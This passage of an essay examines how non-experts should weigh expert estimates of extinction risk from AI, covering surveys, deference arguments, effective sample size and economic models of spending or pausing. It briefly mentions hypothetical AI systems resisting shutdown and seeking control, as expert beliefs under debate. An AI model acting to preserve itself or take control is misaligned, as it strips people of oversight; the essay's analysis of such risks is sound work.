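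The bigger problem is the word "theirs" in step 4. In step 2, three groups each have a different kind of knowledge, but each published estimate comes from people who answered the whole question. Suppose a machine-learning researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone builds AI systems able and inclined to take control, and a 20 percent chance that governments and companies then fail to stop them, so she answers 10 percent. Her training helps her estimate the first number, but the second is an amateur's guess about politics. With a political scientist's estimate of 4 or 80 percent in its place, her answer would be 2 or 40 percent.

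Even the technical half of the question covers more than AI. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses a complaint from Marcus, a well-known critic of the field, that most AI insiders who predict doom know very little about the areas where they imagine the disaster starting. Someone who expects an engineered virus to kill everyone is making a claim about biology and public health, and years of training language models don't help much with either.

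The argument would work better if each group answered only its own part of the question and someone combined the answers. The medians from ESPAI, XPT and LEAP aren't produced this way. Even on LEAP's panel, which draws on several disciplines, each member forecasts the whole catastrophe, so the median is the middle of many mixed guesses. Discussion could also spread the knowledge, but XPT gave participants months for it and few changed their minds.

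### Judging experts by their arguments

An outsider may be able to assess experts without being able to assess the question they are answering. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

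A novice will find it hard to judge experts by their arguments, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. But she can still learn something from watching them debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections unanswered, that is some evidence, though not conclusive, that the first knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to speed and polish, because good coaching can also produce them.

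Outsiders can assess AI-safety specialists' arguments fairly well, because the specialists have set out in detail how things might go wrong and critics can attack each step. XPT's superforecasters and experts at least wrote down their reasons. Most machine-learning researchers in ESPAI gave a number without an argument, so an outsider has nothing to assess. Social scientists argue in public as individuals, but the large panels don't publish social scientists' reasoning separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment came closest to a long, fair debate, but the two sides finished almost as far apart as they began, so an outsider would have struggled to name a winner.

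An exchange in September 2026 shows how far a novice can get. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had argued in an open letter that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to superhuman machines, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 at everything, and cited research in which a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also recalled a joke paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

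A novice can follow this and reasonably conclude that Alexander has answered the objection. But Pinker also argued that such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. To judge that argument, the novice would need to know what goals training tends to give AI systems, which is the kind of esoteric question she wanted an expert's help with.

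### How many AI experts know the arguments

An expert's opinion is worth more if she has considered the main arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew some basic concepts in AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

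The table shows the share who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of systems more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% |
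| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Only 21 percent of the experts in Field's survey said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (The abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it at all.) Instrumental convergence is one of the main reasons people give for expecting an AI system to resist being switched off, so most of these experts seem not to have studied a central part of the case for worry.

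Field describes two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. People in the tool camp knew less about safety concepts and wanted artificial general intelligence sooner.

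The camps overlap. Each is a set of correlated beliefs, and many people hold some from both. In the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed with both.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we could always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. If that's right, an outsider should give less weight to the unworried experts, because many of them haven't looked into the research.

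Alternatively, people may learn these terms because they are already worried. Hardly anyone comes across "coherent extrapolated volition" by accident, and someone who finds the subject silly won't read enough to pick up the vocabulary. The survey's recruitment adds to the problem, since most of its safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded it. Its occupation percentages fit 86 people rather than 111, which would make only eight of them safety researchers, but even eight could account for a good part of some weak correlations. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which explains about 5 percent of the variation in opinion.

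Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped decide between the two interpretations. Each respondent read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about AI or other technology, or a news article that did not discuss existential risk. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern more than the news article did, but Field found no clear effect. This is only weak evidence against the ignorance interpretation, because each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got past this stage.

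The vocabulary test may also understate what people know. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although only 37 percent knew even a little about "instrumental convergence". Many respondents evidently had the idea, or something close to it, without knowing the name. The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning concepts. Both readings are probably partly true, but the survey is too small to show how far each one is.

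### Why a thousand answers aren't a thousand judgements

A survey of a thousand or more researchers is not good evidence just because it is large. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing from hearing it from a hundred followers, even if he is usually right.

A second expert's agreement can add no evidence even if he doesn't always follow the first. Suppose an expert has an 80 percent chance of calling AI dangerous if it is, and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. An outsider who starts at even odds should move to two to one when the expert calls it dangerous. If an equally reliable second expert independently reaches the same view, she should move to four to one. But suppose the second expert repeats whatever the first says 80 percent of the time, whether or not it's true. His agreement is then just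 as likely if the first expert is wrong, so she should stay at two to one. On Goldman's analysis, the second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he would be less likely to agree were the claim false.

Real experts fall somewhere between followers and independent witnesses, and a standard formula in statistics shows how much the dependence costs. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent people would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

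m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For a thousand respondents and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3.

| Respondents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3, ten people provide as much information as about 2.7 independent opinions, and another 990 people raise that only to about 3.3. Even a million respondents would add almost nothing more, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

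The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. Measuring it would require knowing the right answer and checking how far people's errors went in the same direction. The spread of survey answers doesn't reveal it, because a shared error moves all the answers together. In the 2023 ESPAI wave, answers to the general question had a standard deviation of 23 points. If the errors were independent, the mean of 1,321 answers would typically be off by 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points. If their correlation were 0.3, the shared part of the error would have a standard deviation of 23 × √(0.3/0.7), or about 15 points, nearly as large as the mean (16.2 percent).

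ESPAI can still be used to measure what researchers believe. For that purpose, each respondent counts as one, and the remaining problem is that those who chose to respond may differ from those who didn't. The effective number of respondents matters only when someone treats their average as a measure of the risk.

The members of every group probably share some errors. Goldman points out that people who work in the same field are commonly influenced by the same third person, even if they never influence each other. Machine-learning researchers work in many countries and specialties, which makes them more independent, but those who haven't thought much about extinction have probably taken their impressions from the same headlines. The superforecasters discuss questions with one another. AI-safety specialists read many of the same authors, and Bensinger's high estimates may have influenced some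 of the answers in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. Social scientists from different disciplines might be the most independent, but nobody has published enough of their answers separately to see whether they agree.

Agreement between groups would be more persuasive than agreement within one, but ML researchers, economists and superforecasters do not agree. If they had all arrived at about 5 percent by their different methods, an outsider would have a good reason to take that figure seriously.

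### Credentials, interests and records

Third parties have assessed all these groups, but mostly for abilities other than judging existential risk from AI. Reviewers who accept a NeurIPS paper are vouching for its machine learning. Universities certify economists and political scientists in their own subjects. Superforecasters have the most objective credential because they earned it through scored predictions, but those predictions were mostly about the coming year. AI-safety specialists depend on a small number of employers and funders, many of whom already think the risk is serious. Goldman notes that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with whoever grants them, so support from these employers and funders is weaker evidence of expertise than support from sceptics would be.

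Prestige in another field can also be mistaken for expertise. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety in 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he says he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, not because he was an expert. Someone who saw his name on the panel could easily have taken it as an endorsement of a high estimate.

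Goldman also says that a novice should discount an expert who is likely to be biased if the rival expert is not. He cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those paid for by drug companies. In AI, it isn't clear in which direction experts' interests would bias them. Company researchers could lose money if alarm leads to strict regulation, so their warnings might be unusually honest. Prospect's essay argues that boosters and doomers alike proclaim how awesome the technology is, in which case a warning would also help advertise it. Academic researchers have weaker versions of both interests.

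The incentives of safety specialists are also in dispute. In the comments on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one reader says that becoming an AI-safety researcher wouldn't make a list of the top thousand ways to get rich and famous. Another replies that these researchers' job security and status depend on the risk being high. Both could be right, because someone can enter a field without seeking money or status and ten years later still find it hard to conclude that the field isn't needed.

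Superforecasters have no obvious financial stake, but Alexander reports a worry that they have a professional stake. Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so they risk little by giving an estimate that is too low. Social scientists who don't work on AI probably have the least to gain either way.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence, because a novice can check it without training. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see. A forecast of extinction can't be confirmed this way, because nobody would be alive to check it. On nearer-term questions, the XPT's two groups have done about equally well overall, and the evidence for AI-safety specialists and social scientists as groups is thinner.

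Individuals' track records also need careful reading. Alexander argues for distrusting Pinker now because in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger language models would get much smarter, and IT之家 reports that Pinker admits he underestimated them. That is a fair reason to doubt his views on how capable AI will become, but much weaker evidence against his view on whether capable AI will try to dominate people, which hasn't yet been shown right or wrong.

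Whether such checks can help a novice at all is controversial. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, argues that assessing the people who testify won't reliably take a novice from doubt to a better-justified belief. It agrees with Goldman, though, that trying to settle the experts' question herself is extremely unpromising. For AI risk, the checks rule out a few reasons for trusting a number, such as that a famous person or a thousand people gave it, but they don't show which group to defer to.

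### Adopting the median

An outsider who wants to defer to "the experts" must first decide which ones count, and that decision largely determines the answer she gets. The simplest policy is to adopt the median answer from one group. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* did roughly this with the 2023 survey of researchers. It reported the median answer to a question about extinction or disempowerment as a finding by "leading AI scientists" that AI has a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity. From other groups, the outsider would get 0.38, 3 or 25 percent, for somewhat different events.

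Moving part of the way is more reasonable, and it is all that step 4 requires. Suppose a journalist thinks the risk is 0.01 percent and learns that the median researcher says 5 percent. If she gives the two figures equal weight, the plain average is 2.5 percent, and averaging on the odds scale gives 0.23 percent. Either way, her estimate rises at least 20-fold. If she gives the researchers only a tenth of the weight, the plain average is 0.5 percent and the odds average is 0.02 percent. Deference can therefore shift an extreme opinion a long way, but the argument for it doesn't determine how much weight to give the researchers or which average to use.

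Governments could also misread a low forecast. A comment published with Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters may be counting on regulation. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90 percent chance of strict rules, and puts the risk at 0.1 percent with them and 3 percent without. Her overall estimate is 0.39 percent, about the same as the superforecasters' median. A minister who concludes from that figure that no rules are needed has misunderstood it, because she puts the risk without them at 3 percent. The example is plausible, since sceptical teams in XPT cited regulators among their reasons for low forecasts.

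### Following the best forecasters

The result of deferring to whichever group has the best short-run record depends on which record counts. Superforecasters have the better reputation from earlier tournaments, which favours their estimate of 0.38 percent. The experts did better on XPT's AI questions, which favours their estimate of 3 percent. An outsider could defend either choice, so the rule doesn't constrain her much. Picking out the most accurate individuals doesn't help either, because their extinction forecasts aren't consistently high or low.

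### Concluding that there is no consensus

Hanania, writing in September 2026, argues that the usual reason for trusting experts is missing here because their answers vary so widely. He starts from a chart of expert answers from 2022, which range from 0.1 to 100 percent and are spread about evenly on a log scale, and he reads the December 2024 answers the same way.

He is right that there is no consensus on a number, so no single figure can be quoted as "the expert view". The answers still have some value. If they are spread evenly on a log scale from 0.1 to 100 percent, a third lie between 0.1 and 1 percent, a third between 1 and 10 percent, and a third above 10 percent. An outsider who thinks the risk is one in a million would then disagree with all of them, and one who is certain of catastrophe would disagree with nearly all.

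Disagreement among experts doesn't entitle an outsider to go back to whatever she believed before. If two doctors give a patient a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of having a fatal illness, and he can't tell which doctor is better, he should be much less sure that he is healthy. The argument is weaker for AI, because doctors have seen similar patients and their records can be checked. Still, wide disagreement among people with some relevant knowledge gives an outsider reason to be unsure about extinction rather than dismiss it.

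### Judging the arguments directly

Several critics want outsiders to ignore the numbers and ask for the reasoning. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) asks readers to imagine its two authors predicting an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would demand their evidence, because a probability has no authority by itself. The essay argues that AI-risk estimates, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts, don't come from a validated method. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that it is easier to make up a number when a question has too many strands to keep in one's head.

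Gowers, for example, chose to work through the matter himself. He had always worried more about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had given AI risk much less thought. He still deferred to them in a small way, by taking their concern as a reason to spend time on the question, but he didn't adopt anyone's estimate. Even a very sceptical reader of the surveys could do the same.

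An outsider who judges the arguments independently ends up with one more opinion, and not a very stable one. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira interviewed the economist Noah Smith in 2026 about a tenfold rise in his estimate of the risk. Smith had discussed the subject publicly for some time, and he changed his mind partly because AI agents that can act on their own had arrived. His main scenario is now something much worse than COVID-19. A reader who spends a weekend on the arguments, with no interviewer asking questions, is at least as likely as Smith to overlook an important scenario.

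An outsider does better if she splits the argument into narrower questions and defers to the relevant experts on each. She can ask machine-learning researchers whether current training methods reliably produce the goals that developers intend, virologists whether a pathogen could kill everyone, and political scientists how often rival states have agreed to restrain a valuable technology. Each of these groups has real expertise on its question, some evidence and a fair chance of noticing a member's mistake. She still has to combine their answers into an overall view herself, and she may do it badly, but she will know which parts of that view rest on her own judgment.

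## What a median of 5 or 10 percent supports in policy

To make a decision, a minister often needs to know only whether the probability of extinction is above or below the level that would change her decision. That level is very different for a research budget and for a ban.

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a 5 percent risk of extinction means 410 million expected deaths. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent means 31 million, more than four times the official death toll of COVID-19. The 410 million figure is too high if part of the researchers' 5 percent is for disempowerment that leaves people alive. It may instead be too low, because expected harm depends on the mean estimate (16.2 percent) rather than the median.

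### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks what a society should pay to lower the risk if it cares only about people already alive. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. Jones points out that, at this value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

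The right budget also depends on what the money can buy. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent over about a decade if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. With his other baseline values, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, solves

e^(6.93s) = 423 × δ × (1 − s)²,

where δ is the risk without any spending. The left side grows because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The last term shrinks because people who give up more consumption miss it more.

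| Risk over the decade | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.38% | about 5% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | about 33% |

Jones gives the results for 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 percent. The other two results come from putting the superforecasters' and researchers' medians into his equation. The researchers' median is 13 times the superforecasters', and the resulting budget is about six times as large. Even the smaller budget exceeds the nearly 4 percent of GDP that the United States gave up during the pandemic.

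A budget of a third of GDP shouldn't be taken literally, because Jones guessed how much spending can reduce the risk. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact number, but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

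The timing of the risk matters a lot in this model. The equation gives a budget of zero for any risk below about 0.24 percent over the decade. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent covers the whole period to 2100, and their median for 2050 was 0.03 percent. A superforecaster could therefore accept all of Jones's assumptions and still recommend spending nothing extra for now, unless she knew of a measure much more effective than he assumes. The AI experts' 1.1 percent by 2050 is close to his baseline figure, though it covers a longer period.

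### Whether to stop

The size of the median matters more for a decision to halt AI development. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Society should accept the risk if the value of a future with AI, multiplied by the chance of surviving, is greater than the value of a future without it.

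The answer turns on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter called γ. When γ is 2, Jones's assumptions make a year of life worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average. A year is worth 6 now, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7, however rich people become. He discounts the future by 1 percent a year for impatience and 1 percent for the chance of dying, so with growth rate g the whole future is worth

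7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g).

This comes to 325 with 2 percent growth and 341.7 with 10 percent. The highest risk worth taking is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

Medical progress raises the highest acceptable risk far more than wealth does. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, the future with AI is worth 458, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. Each extra year of life adds 6 or 7, while greater wealth can only raise the value of a year from 6 towards 7.

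| Value of extra consumption | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | With the death rate halved as well |
|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (γ about 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Falls fastest (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

A risk of 0.38 percent is below every limit in the table, so someone who believes that estimate should go ahead. A risk of 5 percent is almost exactly at the limit when γ is 2 and AI brings only wealth, and 10 percent is well above it. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, even 10 percent is acceptable in every row. People who agree on the risk can therefore disagree about stopping because they expect different medical benefits, which the surveys of extinction risk don't cover.

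These limits should be compared with the risk if powerful AI is built. Overall forecasts are lower because they include the chance that nobody builds it. When participants in the 2022 tournament (XPT) assumed that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the AI experts' median for extinction rose to 6 percent, above the 4.9 percent limit, and the superforecasters' median rose to 1 percent, still below it.

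Another difficulty is whose preferences should count. In the model, people who consume little gain more from growth than rich people do, and should accept more risk. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* quotes Jones as saying that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction is worse than that and would want lower limits on acceptable risk.

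Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, extend the analysis to disasters that come long after AI systems take control. They too find that even a low risk justifies large spending on safety. If nobody can reduce the risk to zero, a planner acting for humanity might prefer to give up transformative AI. As in Jones's model, this conclusion can fail if well-being has no upper limit as consumption grows.

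Jones compares developing AI now with never developing it, and he acknowledges that waiting until the risk is lower might be better than either. His assumptions allow a rough calculation of how long a wait would be worthwhile. If 1 percent of 8.2 billion people die each year and AI would halve that, each year of delay means 41 million deaths that AI would have prevented. A delay that eliminated a 5 percent risk of extinction would save 410 million expected lives, so it could last ten years before it lost more lives than it saved. For a risk of 0.38 percent, the limit is about nine months. The calculation is biased against delay, because it counts postponing an old person's death the same as saving a child and ignores everyone not yet born. Even so, the two medians support pauses of very different lengths.

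### The case for ignoring the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't do such calculations at all. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events in the past. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimate might change by 20 percent if they chose a different set of drivers. Forecasters of AI extinction have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these is evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths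 AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that this would give a very low probability, but only for current technology.

A forecaster could also derive the probability from a model of how the event would happen. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can roughly estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, but those estimates don't show whether people would keep control of the resulting system.

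The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the 75th percentile estimate among XPT's AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among its superforecasters. They say the participants' written reasons contain the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer. A good track record could make up for missing reasons, but they argue that no record could show skill at judging very small probabilities.

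To illustrate this, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that it never goes below 1 percent, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the first is better would take about a trillion questions with the Brier score, or a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

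The example shows that exaggeration would be hard to detect, but not that the estimates for AI are exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates probably are too high, mainly because worried people are drawn to the field, and they deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants restrictions has to justify the estimates. This is more a political principle than a statistical point, and someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it could equally put the burden of proof on the companies.

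Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. In the discussion of their essay on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions would make it worse either. He added that a sensible policy should also work out well if the risk is high.

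### Deciding without an agreed probability

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare and distant events can be useful for policy. One of Hickman's reasons is that they let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to forecast milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it doesn't help much with extinction, because nobody can build up a record of predicting it correctly.

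Every decision about whether to reduce the risk implies something about its probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose a programme would cost the American government $34 billion and remove a tenth of the extinction risk. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the programme's benefits exceed its cost if the risk is above 0.01 percent. Officials who reject it must think the risk is lower, doubt that the programme would work, or value lives less than their own agencies do.

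Working backwards like this makes the disagreement between the expert groups less important. All the medians for 2100 are far above 0.01 percent, and the superforecasters' 0.03 percent for 2050 is also above it, so the groups could agree on this programme without settling which of them is right. They would instead have to decide whether it would remove a tenth of the risk, which is far more than Jones assumes such a sum could achieve. The disagreement matters more for a ban on advanced AI, because the thresholds range from about 2 to 57 percent and some of them fall between the groups' medians.

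In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) takes a position between the two sides. He wants experts to keep giving estimates, but to separate randomness from ignorance. He imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could, because the three unseen sides might all have one. If asked for the probability of a star, she might say a third, based on the sides she has seen, but that answer wouldn't show how little she knows.

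In the same way, an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent may have solid evidence that it is about that high, or almost no evidence in either direction. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against catastrophe. The answers would help a minister see whether more research could change the estimate, but to decide whether to act before that research is done, she would still need a threshold for action and some idea of whether the risk is above it.

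Neither side seems to have persuaded the other. The title of a 2026 version of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds "(still)" before "too unreliable".

### Low forecasts that count on regulation

A low forecast that assumes strict rules is not an argument against those rules. Jones's model illustrates how large the effect could be. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent without any spending and 0.67 percent if society spends the optimal amount, so a forecaster who expects optimal spending should answer 0.67 percent. If spending could remove up to 80 percent of the risk, the optimal budget would be about a fifth of GDP and would leave a risk of 0.39 percent, almost the same as the superforecasters' median. If a government then cancelled the spending because the forecast was so low, the risk would return to 1 percent.

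For asteroids, forecasters can avoid the problem by estimating the risk as if nobody would try to deflect one. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that this is harder with AI, because companies want their products to do what customers ask. Some work on controlling AI would go on without any regulation, so there is no clear case in which nobody acts. Forecasters could instead give two estimates, one with a particular law and one without it. XPT's published medians don't separate the two cases. A high forecast doesn't support a particular law any better, since the forecaster may expect the law to fail.

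### From the survey to the headline

Medians often reach policymakers without their definitions. In its 2024 press release about its survey, AI Impacts wrote "extinction" where the question also covered permanent disempowerment, and headlines did the same. Gizmodo also added a cause, that AI would become "uncontrollable", but the 5 percent came from the general question, which gave no cause. The question about losing control had a median of 10 percent.

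Gizmodo also understated one result. It reported that about half of the optimistic researchers gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, but nearly half of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

Specialists mix up definitions too. Growiec and Prettner define "doom" as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but their table of estimates includes the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, which is for extinction alone. The difference matters for the economics because the models count the loss as everyone's death. If someone puts most of her 5 percent on a future in which people live comfortably without power, 5 percent is too high a figure to use in Jones's equation.

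### Ten percent from 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk questioned 241 language models from 33 developers. The median of their answers was also 10 percent, which seems to support the researchers' latest median. Kauk questioned each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause given in 88 percent of the answers at default settings.

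The match is not independent confirmation, because the models have probably learned from published estimates of this risk. The 18 percent of explanations that mentioned experts, surveys or similar sources may understate this influence, since an explanation can leave out what shaped the answer. Models from different companies also train on much of the same text. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, which is only a guess, all 241 would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent judgements.

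Most of the models probably didn't copy the researchers' new median, since half of them came out before 5 March 2026 and the survey team published it that September. But 10 percent was already familiar as the median for the survey's question about control in 2022 and 2023, and as Toby Ord's estimate in 2020.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the figure rose from 7 percent at the lowest prices to 13 percent at the highest. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so this could mean that better reasoning leads to more worry, but they may also just have memorized more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published ones out of the training data. Until someone does, a minister who reads the surveys and then asks a chatbot is probably not getting an independent second opinion.

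### A statement without a probability

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not estimate the risk. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no executives from Meta.

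The statement is evidence of agreement about priorities. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38 percent and someone who puts it at 25 percent could both sign it, because, as Jones's budgets suggest, both risks may be large enough to justify substantial spending. It also avoids several problems of the surveys, because there is no average to choose and no scale on which to round. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who strongly disagree with the statement, call it "admirably blunt" and prefer its bluntness to vague fears presented as precise numbers.

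The statement can't show how common this opinion is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and declined to sign. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, but that only proves the signatories are real. Their motives are also open to question. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That suspicion applies more to the executives than to the academics, who had no product to sell.

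The statement also does not mention halting AI development, the decision that depends most on the size of the risk. The heads of the three companies signed it and kept building more powerful systems. That is consistent with its wording, since a government can treat pandemics as a global priority without closing its virology laboratories.
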